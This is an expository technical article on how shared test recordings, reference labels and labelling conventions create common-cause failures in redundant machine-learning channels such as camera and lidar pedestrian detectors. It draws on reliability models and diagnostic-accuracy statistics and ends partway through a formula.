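# Shared test data and ground truth as a common cause of failure in verifying redundant machine-learning channels

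## What does it mean for redundant channels to share their test data and ground truth?

Redundant channels are two or more components that perform the same safety task, arranged so that the system fails only if enough of them fail together. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes such a pair at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where a software-based protection system of about 100,000 lines of code runs beside a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut down the reactor on its own. Developers of machine-learning systems use the same arrangement when, for example, they give a car one pedestrian detector that uses camera images and another that uses laser measurements.

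The second channel is meant to catch what the first one misses. For learned components, the evidence that it does so comes largely from tests. Engineers run each channel on recorded data and compare its outputs with reference labels (also called ground truth), the answers treated as correct. If engineers test both channels with the same recordings and labels, a defect in that data can affect both channels and also the test that should have exposed the problem.

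### Redundancy and common-cause failure

A *demand* is one occasion on which a channel must give a correct output, such as one pedestrian to detect. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a channel, or the whole system, fails on a demand drawn at random from real operation. Where either channel alone can keep the system safe, the system fails only on a *coincident failure*, in which both channels fail on the same demand:

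P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The probability that B fails on a demand where A fails equals B's ordinary failure probability only if the channels fail independently. Only then can one multiply the two channels' failure probabilities to get the system's. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands, independence would give one system failure in a million. If B also fails on a tenth of the demands that A fails on, the system fails once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Rushby regard the one-in-a-million claim as wrong on its face, because careful experiments with separately developed programs have shown that independence cannot be assumed. Some demands are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for both channels.

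A *common-cause failure* is a coincident failure with one shared cause. Some engineers call it a common-mode failure, including Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), whose *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* collects cases from aviation and spaceflight. The Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. The same numeric overflow shut down the backup and, moments later, the active unit. Separate development teams offer some protection, but only against errors introduced after their work separates. Ashmore and colleagues note that writing several versions of a program cannot fix an incorrect requirement, and that the avionics software standard DO-178C treats shared requirements as a remaining source of common errors.

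A learned component has no complete written requirement of that kind. Its behaviour comes from a data sample, as Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*. Its tests also come from a data sample, and each test case pairs an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, with the expected outcome, here the type of sign. Labelled data therefore serves much of the purpose that a requirements document serves for ordinary software, and an error in it can affect two channels even if their teams have never met.

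### Two meanings of "validation"

Developers divide labelled data by use. They use training data to fit the model's parameters and a second portion to tune it, which includes choosing settings and comparing candidate models. They then evaluate the finished model on test data, which should not have been used to build it.

Machine-learning practitioners call the data used for tuning the "validation set". In safety engineering, validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. The EU's AI Act uses the term in the machine-learning sense. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, validation data are used to evaluate and tune a trained system, while testing data are used to evaluate it independently before it goes on the market. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial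 Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks makers of medical devices not to use "validation" for training and tuning in their submissions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses, citing the safety definition from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, and elsewhere calling the tuning set "validation". When a safety argument states that "the validation data were independent", the reader therefore needs to find out whether this concerns the release decision or only tuning.

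Two other terms avoid the clash. A *development test set* is test data whose results are used to correct, tune or select a channel. An *acceptance dataset* is test data used to decide whether a finished channel or system may be released. Which term applies depends on how the data is used, not on how it is labelled. If a team fails acceptance, reworks its detector with the failed cases in mind and tests again on the same data, that data has become a development test set. For much the same reason, Jöckel and colleagues call for a new test dataset whenever developers have to build a new model after a failed test.

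### Labels and labelling conventions

In driving data, most reference labels are boxes. An annotator draws a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian in a recording, and a detection later counts as correct if its box is in about the same place. The *labelling convention* is the set of written and unwritten rules for what annotators label, how they label it, and what they ignore.

*Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, includes the instructions its annotators received. An object visible to other sensors needs at least ten laser points to get a box. Reflections get no label. People in or on a vehicle are included in the vehicle's box, and a pedestrian with a stroller gets one box for both, so a child in the stroller gets no separate box. Under the general rules, annotators should not label unclear objects, but a later rule assigns these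 objects to an "unsure" category that is missing from the list of categories. The annotators must have resolved this conflict somehow, and their choice is also part of the convention.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found similar doubts in the car industry when they interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One expert recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Another said that nobody can write explicit guidelines for scenarios that are still unknown.

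### A running example: two pedestrian detectors

For example, a car might brake if either of two detectors reports a pedestrian ahead. One detector uses camera images, and the other uses lidar, a laser scanner that times reflected pulses to produce a 3D point cloud. Different teams build the detectors with different software and training recordings. But one supplier labels all the recordings under the same convention, drawing a box around a person only if at least ten lidar points fall on them. Both detectors must then pass a test on the same acceptance dataset, which the same supplier also labels.

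The car is invented, but real datasets are built in similar ways. The public dataset nuScenes holds 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars that all share one set of 3D boxes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers discarded boxes without any lidar or radar points, since these probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. Scale AI drew the labels and did not document its quality checks, although the nuScenes team added many of its own. *STCrowd* (2022), a pedestrian dataset with both camera and lidar data, leaves out anyone with fewer than 15 lidar points. Such rules have a sensible motive, because an annotator can hardly place an accurate 3D box around a handful of points.

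In the example, a woman stands between two parked vans, about to cross. The camera image shows her head and shoulders clearly, but only four lidar points land on her, so the annotator draws no box.

Training repeatedly adjusts the detector's parameters so that its outputs agree better with the labels, and it treats any part of the image without a box as background. Each time the camera detector responds to an unlabelled head between two vans, training weakens that response. One such correction has little effect, but a labelling rule omits every person in that position, in both teams' recordings, so the detectors may well learn to ignore such people altogether. Training software can also introduce a similar rule of its own. For example, the open-source toolkit MMDetection3D generally treats a nuScenes box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point.

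The lidar detector had little chance of finding her with only four points. The camera detector could have found her, and the designers wanted a second sensor for this kind of case. But the ten-point rule also excludes her from the camera detector's test, because the lidar returned too few points.

Suppose that a person in the same position appears in the acceptance dataset, again without a box. The scoring software pairs reported boxes with reference boxes where it can, then counts each unpaired reference box as a miss and each unpaired report as a false alarm. Here both detectors report nothing and there is no reference box, so the software records the coincident failure as two correct results. If the camera detector had reported the person, the software would have counted a false alarm, and the camera team would have had a reason to tune that response away. The test report would also contain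 little sign of the problem, because reports on learned components commonly give an overall score without listing the failed cases, as Jöckel and colleagues note.

An ordinary shared training defect is easier to detect. Abbaspour and colleagues give a lack of night recordings as an example of an incomplete dataset. If neither team had any to train on, both detectors might miss people at night, which would also be a common-cause failure. But an acceptance dataset with night scenes and correct boxes would reveal the misses in both scores. Even if the acceptance data lacked night scenes too, a reviewer could discover the gap by sorting the recordings by time of day. Neither check would reveal the problem with the person between the vans, because the scene is in the dataset and counts towards its coverage of daylight and parked vehicles, and only the box is missing. A demand like this, with a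 wrong or missing reference label, is a *reference defect*.

Sharing test data and ground truth can therefore do harm in two ways. Shared test cases can leave the same faults in both channels, because both teams repair the faults that those cases trigger and neither team finds the rest. Shared wrong labels hide faults, because a channel that makes the same error as the label is marked correct. The first problem can occur even if every label is correct, and the second even if nobody uses the test results to improve a channel.

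### What exactly the channels share

Redundant channels with "the same test data" can share up to four things: the test items, the labels, the convention and the pass criteria. A project can separate some of these and still share the others.

The test items are the recordings. If two teams use recordings of the same streets on the same afternoons, both tests contain the same pedestrians, and any situation missing from one test is also missing from the other. The teams could still commission separate labels for those recordings.

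Labels are the boxes that annotators actually drew, including their mistakes. An annotator who overlooks a clearly visible child creates a reference defect that no rule called for, and a second look can catch it. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports that a separate team double-checked the annotations on its street images, and that missed and invented objects each had to stay within 1% of the annotated number. Such checks can catch slips, but they won't add a box for the woman between the vans, because a checker who follows the same instructions will agree that she should have none.

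Channels can share a convention without sharing any recordings or labels. Two manufacturers might test in different countries, with different annotators, and both apply a ten-point minimum without having agreed on it. The *Mixed Signals* instructions list default answers for questions that the customer leaves open, including the ten-point minimum and the rule about people on vehicles. Two customers who skip the same questions would presumably get the same rules.

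Pass criteria specify which boxes count, how closely a report must match and what success rate is enough. In *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, some classes are so ambiguous that the scoring penalises neither finding nor missing them. *Far3Det* (2022), a paper on detecting distant objects, reports that the standard evaluation for the nuScenes dataset drops objects with no lidar points by default. These make up 15.6% of annotated objects across all classes. About a third of these, or 5.44% of all annotated objects, had nothing in front of them.

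This does not quite match the account by Fong and colleagues, in which the makers discarded boxes without lidar or radar points during annotation. Some of the remaining boxes may hold radar points, or the removal may happen at scoring. Either way, a miss does not lower the detector's score, but the stage at which boxes are removed matters to anyone who wants to repair the test. *Far3Det* could put the unobstructed objects back into the evaluation because their boxes still existed. If nobody drew a box, someone has to go back to the original recording.

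## How does testing two channels on the same cases make them fail together?

Even when the labels are correct, two teams that repair their channels against the same test cases tend to leave the same faults in both. In 2004, researchers at City University London derived the size of this effect for conventional software.

### Separately built channels already fail together

The derivation starts from a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for programs written to the same specification by teams that never communicate. They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might have produced. The *difficulty* of a demand x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

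Two independently drawn programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any single demand their failures are independent. But nobody can say which demand will come next, and averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. If one program fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

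Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example with four possible programs and five kinds of demand. Every program correctly handles the kind that makes up 99% of demands. On each of the other four kinds, a randomly drawn program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Across all demands, its probability of failure is 0.0058. If two randomly drawn programs failed independently, both would fail on the same demand with probability 0.0000336, but the actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

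Experiments also show programs failing together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of a million random inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students and found 429 coincident failures, where independence predicts about 115.

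Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, giving each channel its own difficulty function, θA(x) and θB(x). The variance in the model then becomes the covariance of these two functions, which is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the channels would fail together less often than independent channels would, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

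### What a shared test suite adds

These models describe programs that no longer change. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended them to cover testing and repair. They treated the test suite, like the program, as a random draw. The same procedure for choosing test cases could have produced many suites, only some of which would have exposed a particular fault.

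| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | one particular demand, such as a pedestrian on crutches |
| π | one particular version of a channel |
| S(π) | the probability that a team produces version π |
| t | one particular test suite |
| T | a suite drawn at random |
| M(t) | the probability that the draw yields suite t |
| υ(π, x, t) | 1 if version π still fails on x after testing on t and repair, otherwise 0 |
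| ξ(x, t) | the probability that a random version still fails on x after testing on t: the sum of υ(π, x, t) S(π) over all versions |
| ζ(x) | the same probability averaged over suites: the sum of ξ(x, t) M(t) over all suites |

Popov and Littlewood assume that the two teams develop their versions independently, that testers notice every failure on a test case, and that repair removes every fault behind that failure without adding new ones. After testing, a version therefore handles every case in its suite, along with any other demands that only the removed faults affected. Testing never makes a version fail on a demand it handled before.

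Suppose first that each team draws its own suite. Both channels fail on x only if υ(π₁, x, t₁) and υ(π₂, x, t₂) both equal 1, so the probability is a sum over all combinations of versions and suites:

P(both fail on x) = Σ υ(π₁, x, t₁) υ(π₂, x, t₂) S(π₁) S(π₂) M(t₁) M(t₂)

No factor involves both teams. The sum therefore splits into a product of two sums, one for each team, and each of them equals ζ(x):

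P(both fail on x, separate suites) = ζ(x)²

With a shared suite there is only one t, and it appears in both scores. For a fixed t, the sum over versions still splits and gives ξ(x, t)². Averaging that over all suites gives

P(both fail on x, shared suite) = Σ ξ(x, t)² M(t) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

The last step uses the rule that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The variance is positive unless all suites are equally good at removing failures on x, a condition Popov and Littlewood call unrealistic.

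For example, suppose one version in ten fails on pedestrians on crutches before testing. Half of all suites expose the fault and cut the failure probability to 0. The other half leave it at 0.1, so ζ(x) is 0.05. With separate suites, both channels fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. With a shared suite, the probability is ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, twice as high as with separate suites.

Each channel fails on x with probability 0.05 under either arrangement, so the difference does not show up in their separate reliability figures, only when one channel fails. If A fails, its suite missed the fault. If B used the same suite, that suite also missed the fault in B, and B fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.05.

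Without any testing, both channels would fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. A shared suite still halves that probability, and separate suites cut it to a quarter. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, warn against confusing a switch from shared to separate tests with dropping the shared test altogether. The switch leaves each channel as reliable as before, whereas dropping the test removes the link between the channels but presumably makes both less reliable.

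The variance can reach 0.25, in the extreme case where testing with half the suites leaves every version correct on x and testing with the other half leaves every version failing on it. Both channels would then fail on x half the time with a shared suite and a quarter of the time with separate ones. Popov and Littlewood say the difference may be substantial, but they do not suggest that values this large are likely.

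Averaged over all demands, the result for a shared suite has three terms:

P(both fail) = (average of ζ)² + Var(ζ) + average over x of Var(ξ(x, T))

The squared average is the probability that both channels would fail if their failures were independent. Var(ζ) is the increase Eckhardt and Lee identified, which arises because some cases remain harder than others after testing. The final term comes from sharing the test suite. Using separate suites removes only the final term, so the channels still should not be expected to fail independently.

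Salako and Strigini proved a more general version that covers any random influence reaching both teams, such as a clarification of the specification or the choice of a compiler. If the two development processes are statistically alike, replacing the shared influence with two independent draws from the same distribution never increases the expected probability that both channels fail. The theorem concerns expected values and does not give the size of the benefit. It can help a manager choose between two plans, but a particular pair may be better or worse than average, so someone still has to assess the product.

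### Different methods and longer suites

The proof that sharing test cases does harm depends on both teams using the same development method. With different methods, the extra term for demand x becomes Cov(ξA(x, T), ξB(x, T)), which can be negative if the test suites that help one channel most help the other least.

Suppose a project can afford either low-sun recordings or heavy-rain recordings, and picks one at random. The demand is a pedestrian who appears in heavy rain while the sun is low. Only the low-sun recordings expose the camera detector's fault, and only the heavy-rain recordings expose the lidar detector's. Each detector has its fault with probability 0.1 before testing. If both teams use the same recordings, one team always finds and repairs any fault in its detector, so the detectors never fail together on this demand. If each team draws separately, both sometimes get recordings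 that don't expose their own detector's fault, and the detectors fail together with probability 0.0025.

Nobody seems to know how to make the covariance negative on purpose. Popov and Littlewood could not say what conditions would do so, and they doubted that a negative covariance was realistic. Salako and Strigini repeat that it is hard to imagine how to choose test cases that would produce one. A positive covariance is easier to picture, since a suite with many unusual pedestrians would probably help both detectors and one with few would help neither. Using different sensors is therefore weak grounds for assuming that a shared suite is harmless.

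A better argument for sharing concerns cost. A project that has paid for two suites can merge them and run both channels on every test case. Under perfect repair, this can't be worse than giving each team one half, because extra test cases can only remove more faults. In the crutches example, the merged suite misses the fault only if both halves miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. The pair then fails with probability ¼ × 0.1² = 0.0025, the same as with separate suites, while each channel's own failure probability drops from 0.05 to 0.025.

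Popov and Littlewood write that the shorter suites could match the merged one only if the second half of the testing found nothing. That is slightly too strong, since in the example the second half does find faults and the pair's figure is still the same either way. The merged suite does better when the channels fail on x for different reasons. If A is tested on suite 1 and B on suite 2, but only suite 2 exposes A's fault and only suite 1 exposes B's, separate testing misses both faults, which the merged suite would catch.

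The merged suite makes sense if test cases are expensive to create but cheap to run. If running them is the main cost, each channel can afford only one suite, and separate suites are better. Popov and Littlewood thought this second case was more realistic for the software they had in mind. Their model doesn't establish which option is better when both costs are high.

Perception systems are probably closer to the case that favours merging, because recording and labelling driving scenes costs more than running a detector on stored recordings. Pooling the data may well be the better use of a budget for finding faults. But every pooled recording becomes part of a development test set, which leaves no untouched data for the release decision.

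A longer test suite also brings diminishing returns. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that two runs of the same fault-finding procedure together miss more faults than they would if the runs were independent, because the faults that escape the first run tend to be ones the procedure is bad at finding. A second batch of recordings from the same streets will therefore probably reveal fewer new faults than the first did, and the money may be better spent on a different way of looking for faults.

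### Why the gain from a second channel levels off

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, approached the problem by counting faults instead of demands. He assumes a pool of possible faults, where each team independently makes fault i with probability s(i). The expected proportion of one version's faults that the other version also contains is

β = Σ s(i)² / Σ s(i)

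Testing then removes faults until a fraction f of them remains in each version. The effect on β depends on the order of removal. The table assumes that this order is unrelated to how often teams make each fault.

| Order of fault removal | Proportion of common faults after testing |
|---|---|
| The same order in both versions | about β |
| A random order in each version | fβ |
| A fixed order in one version, random in the other | about fβ |

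Suppose that each version starts with 100 faults, of which 10 are common to both, and that testing removes 90% of the faults. If testing removes faults from both versions in the same order, each keeps about 10, of which about one is common. If the orders are random, each still keeps about 10, but on average only 0.1 of them is common, because a common fault has to survive two unrelated tests to remain in both versions. Only one of the two teams has to test differently to get this reduction.

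Bishop finds it somewhat encouraging that a common test strategy need not raise β. This is compatible with Popov and Littlewood's result because Bishop compares the proportion of common faults before and after testing, whereas Popov and Littlewood compare a shared test suite with separate ones. Bishop's model also favours separate tests when the shared and separate suites are compared.

If testing removes the rare mistakes first and the common ones last, β rises towards the largest s(i) in the pool. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults they studied involved two or more programs. One of their hypotheses was, similarly, that compilers and tests catch one-off mistakes, while the common faults come from misconceptions that ordinary checking does not easily reveal.

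To connect β with reliability, Bishop further assumes that common and unique faults cause failures equally often on average, and that unique faults fail independently. If each channel has failure probability p, the pair fails with probability

βp + (1 − β)²p²

The gain from the second channel is p divided by this figure, or 1 / (β + (1 − β)²p). With β at 0.01, a second channel makes the system about 9 times as reliable when p is 0.1, and about 91 times when p is 0.001. The gain never exceeds 1/β, which is 100 here. Once p is small enough, making both channels ten times better makes the pair only about ten times better, whereas it would make the pair a hundred times better if the channels failed independently.

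Bishop compared this curve with results for programs from an online programming contest. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, had analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification. They removed the least reliable programs step by step and calculated the average failure probability of the remaining programs and of pairs of them. While the programs were unreliable on average, the gain from pairing was close to what independence predicts. As the average improved, the gain levelled off at around 100, which corresponds to a β of about 0.01. Other contest problems gave similar graphs.

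The fit supports the shape of the curve but is only a weak test of the claim about fault removal. Nobody repaired a program in this analysis, and the average improved because the worst programs dropped out. Many of the programs may also have already gone through a shared test. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) describes how the contest website checks each submission against a benchmark and replies with messages such as "Correct" or "Wrong Answer".

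Bishop's assumption that teams introduce faults independently has some support. He calculates from the 45 faults in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs that about five programs should have had none, and six did. He offers only limited data for the assumption that the order in which faults are removed is unrelated to their popularity. He proposed simulating different removal orders on the contest programs, which would be a more direct test. The figure of 100 comes from the contest programs, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a pair of pedestrian detectors.

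### What changes when the channels are learned

Machine-learning teams seldom repair a single faulty line of code, but other changes they make play the same part in these models. If a detector misses people on crutches in the development test set, the team can collect more recordings of such people and retrain, or adjust the detection threshold, the confidence above which the detector reports a pedestrian. It can also compare checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, and keep the one with the best score.

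All of these carry information from the test set into the channel. If a development test set contains hardly any distant pedestrians, two teams that raise their thresholds to reduce false alarms will see their scores drop little. Both channels may then miss distant pedestrians, even if the teams never communicate or share training data.

Repair cannot be assumed to be perfect for machine-learning channels. Retraining changes parameters that affect many inputs at once, so a detector may start to miss people it used to find. Raising a threshold deliberately accepts more of one kind of error to reduce another. Conventional repairs can go wrong too, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that there is no limit to how much unreliability a bad fix can add. They cautiously advise treating a repaired program as a new one. Popov and Littlewood offer bounds for imperfect detection and repair, but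 these still assume that repair adds no faults.

The shared-suite formula still holds, because its derivation does not assume that repair can only help. It does require that, once the suite is fixed, what happens to one channel does not depend on what happens to the other. The variance term remains if ξ(x, t) includes the faults that retraining adds and the random variation between training runs. However, testing is no longer guaranteed to improve each channel, so a merged suite is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as two separate ones. Retraining could even increase the variance, because both channels may lose the same ability if both teams respond to the same failed cases by adding the same kind of recording.

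Learned channels may also not be independent to begin with. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) compared the errors of two image-recognition networks after sorting the inputs into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, as a stand-in for difficulty. The errors were least correlated in the most uncertain group, but even there the correlation coefficient was 0.25 for handwritten characters and 0.23 for small photographs, too high for independent failures. Uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, so the inputs within each group must still have varied in difficulty. The result therefore does not rule out independence on each single demand, but it makes independence hard to assume.

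Language models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to earlier work that *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews.

Separate test suites can still be worthwhile when the channels have other sources of dependence. Salako and Strigini's theorem allows for several common influences, provided that they are independent of each other, and shows that separating any one of them either helps or changes nothing. But the theorem requires the two development processes to be statistically similar. Applying the result to a camera detector and a lidar detector requires the further assumption that good suites tend to help both.

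### Does a pure accept-or-reject test also create dependence?

So far the teams have used their test results to change the channels. A strict acceptance test only passes or fails a channel, without changing it. Such a test doesn't affect whether two detectors fail together on people on crutches, for example. This might suggest that both channels can safely share an acceptance dataset as long as nobody reworks a channel afterwards.

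However, the test does affect which channels the project releases. In the earlier example, one candidate in ten fails on pedestrians on crutches, and half of all possible acceptance datasets expose that fault. Each team submits independently built candidates until one passes, and learns only whether each one passes. If the shared dataset exposes the fault, neither released channel has it. If it doesn't expose the fault, each released channel has it with probability 0.1. Both released channels therefore fail on this demand with probability 0.005, compared with 0.0025 for separate datasets, the same probabilities as with repair.

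If each team has only one candidate, and the project releases the pair only when both pass, the figures become about 0.0055 and 0.0028, still a ratio of about two to one. They are slightly higher because more pairs pass on datasets that miss the fault.

Selection alone is enough to create dependence among released pairs, even though it does not change any individual pair. Popov and Littlewood name acceptance testing as a common case in which channels share a test suite. Repair is usually more worrying in practice, because a team can rework a channel many times against the same cases, whereas a single verdict conveys very little information.

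In their experiment, Knight and Leveson required each student's program to pass 200 random cases, with a different set for each program, because they did not want a common test to "filter" common faults. They seem to have feared that one test would remove the same faults from every program and make the programs look more independent than they were. A shared test can do that when it exposes a common fault. When it misses the fault, every program keeps it. On average the second effect is larger, so programs tested on the same cases are more likely to fail together than programs tested on different cases.

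Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how uneven these chances can be. They attempted 69 programs and admitted the 48 that passed 200 test cases. Of the 21 rejected programs, 12 were never produced, five crashed and only four gave a wrong answer. As Shape of Code notes, the agents could not fix a rejected program, so this was close to a pure accept-or-reject test. In each of the three programming languages, at least two of the admitted programs failed together on 419 of the million later inputs. The most widespread mistake was to compute the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

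A fault triggered by 419 inputs in a million will show up in only about 8% of random 200-case sets. If all the programs with this fault are tested on the same set, they will usually all pass and occasionally all fail. If each is tested on its own set, about one in twelve will fail, at random.

Neither experiment compared shared acceptance sets with separate ones, so it is unknown how much dependence shared screening adds in practice. It is clearly not the only source, since the students' programs failed together even though they had separate acceptance sets. However, their testing was not entirely separate, because every student had debugged against the same fifteen sample inputs.

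## What happens to the measured failure rate when the reference labels share the channels' errors?

The calculations so far assumed that every label is correct. When a label is wrong, the scoring software marks a correct output as an error, or an error as a correct output. A channel can therefore look worse or better than it is, depending on whether its errors tend to match those in the labels.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s, because they often evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives formulas for the resulting bias. The same formulas apply to a detector, with the reference labels in place of the older test.

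### When the label errors are independent of the channel's

A simplified test could use a fixed list of places where a pedestrian might stand. At each place, the channel either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, and the label either records one or doesn't. The channel's *sensitivity* is the share of real pedestrians that it reports, so its miss rate is one minus its sensitivity. Its *specificity* is the share of empty places where it reports nothing. The labels have a sensitivity and a specificity too. Real detection datasets contain no such list, so engineers usually count false alarms instead of calculating specificity, but the same reasoning applies.

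| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | the share of places with a real pedestrian |
| Se, Sp | the channel's true sensitivity and specificity |
| SeR, SpR | the reference labels' true sensitivity and specificity |
| m | the share of places with a pedestrian label: q × SeR + (1 − q)(1 − SpR) |

The scoring software has only the labels to go by. It calculates an *apparent* sensitivity, the share of labelled pedestrians that the channel reports. The channel and the label can both indicate a pedestrian because one is there and both are right, or because the place is empty and both are wrong. If the two err independently at places with the same true state, the probabilities multiply:

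apparent sensitivity = [q × Se × SeR + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / m

apparent specificity = [(1 − q) × Sp × SpR + q(1 − Se)(1 − SeR)] / (1 − m)

Subtil and colleagues use values typical of tests for infectious diseases. One patient in ten is ill, the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the reference has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the reference finds 60 of them. It also marks 45 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. On average, the new test is positive for 54 of those 60 ill patients but only 4.5 of those 45 healthy ones. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 58.5 out of 105, or 56%, and its apparent specificity is 86%.

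Subtracting the true values gives the size of the bias:

apparent − true sensitivity = −(1 − q)(1 − SpR)(Se + Sp − 1) / m

apparent − true specificity = −q(1 − SeR)(Se + Sp − 1) / (1 − m)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is positive for any channel that does better than guessing, so with independent errors neither the apparent sensitivity nor the apparent specificity can come out too high. Labels for pedestrians who aren't there lower the apparent sensitivity, and missing labels lower the apparent specificity. *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias* (Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2010) also describes underestimation as the typical result, since an imperfect reference can contradict a correct test result.

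### When the channel and the labels make the same errors

Two sources show *conditional dependence* if they tend to err together even at places with the same true state. Covariance measures this tendency. Let c₁ be the covariance between the channel's reports and the labels at places with a real pedestrian, and c₀ the covariance at empty places. Each is the probability that both indicate a pedestrian, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. The formulas then need one extra term:

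added to the apparent sensitivity: [q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀] / m

added to the apparent specificity: [q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀] / (1 − m)

The covariance c₁ can be no larger than the smaller of Se and SeR, minus their product, and c₀ has the corresponding limit for the two specificities. In the medical example the limits are 0.06 and 0.045. At those values the new test is positive for every patient whom the reference marks as ill, rightly or wrongly. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 56% to 100% and its apparent specificity from 86% to 92%, although both true values are still 90%.

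*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) traces the covariance to a hidden factor that affects both sources. If a share h of pedestrians belongs to a group that is harder for both the channel and the labels, then

c₁ = h(1 − h) × (drop in the channel's sensitivity) × (drop in the labels' sensitivity)

where each drop is the difference between the other pedestrians and the hard group. In simulations for the same paper, ignoring such a factor usually caused little bias when its effect was moderate. But a labelling rule has the most extreme effect possible, because the labels' sensitivity falls from nearly 100% to zero for everyone whom the rule excludes.

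The other drop depends on what the channel has learned. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which re-examines the pedestrian labels in the KITTI driving dataset, reports that its detectors rarely predicted small objects and attributes this to the scarcity of such objects in their training data. Brodley and Friedl (1999) warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that if one mechanism labels all the data, the test portion contains the same systematic errors as the training portion, and a high score may mean that the method has learned those errors well.

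### Which direction the bias takes

Some statisticians had argued that positive dependence always makes a test look too good. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that the bias can go either way. The direction depends on how common the condition is, how accurate the test is, and how strongly the two sources' errors are related among ill and among healthy people. In the notation used here, the apparent sensitivity is too high only if

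q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀ > (1 − q)(1 − SpR)(Se + Sp − 1)

The left side measures how much the shared errors raise the channel's score, and the right side measures how much the score falls because some labels are incorrect on cases the channel gets right. In the version for specificity, the right side is q(1 − SeR)(Se + Sp − 1).

In Walter and colleagues' example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's apparent sensitivity is too low when the condition is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity. If the covariance between test and reference is 0.08, half its maximum, both among people with the condition and among those without it, the apparent sensitivity is 69% when one person in ten has the condition and 89% when nine in ten do. When between a third and two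 thirds of people have it, apparent sensitivity and specificity are both too high.

The two effects can also nearly cancel, leaving the overall score almost unchanged even when many individual cases were scored wrongly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored the best of 103 vision models on images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that earlier models got wrong. With corrected labels, 26% of the answers counted as errors were right, while 13% of those counted as correct named something that was not in the picture. The model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

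For a labelling rule that leaves people out but invents nobody, the direction is much easier to predict. SpR is then 1 and c₀ is 0, so most of the formula disappears:

apparent sensitivity = Se + c₁ / SeR

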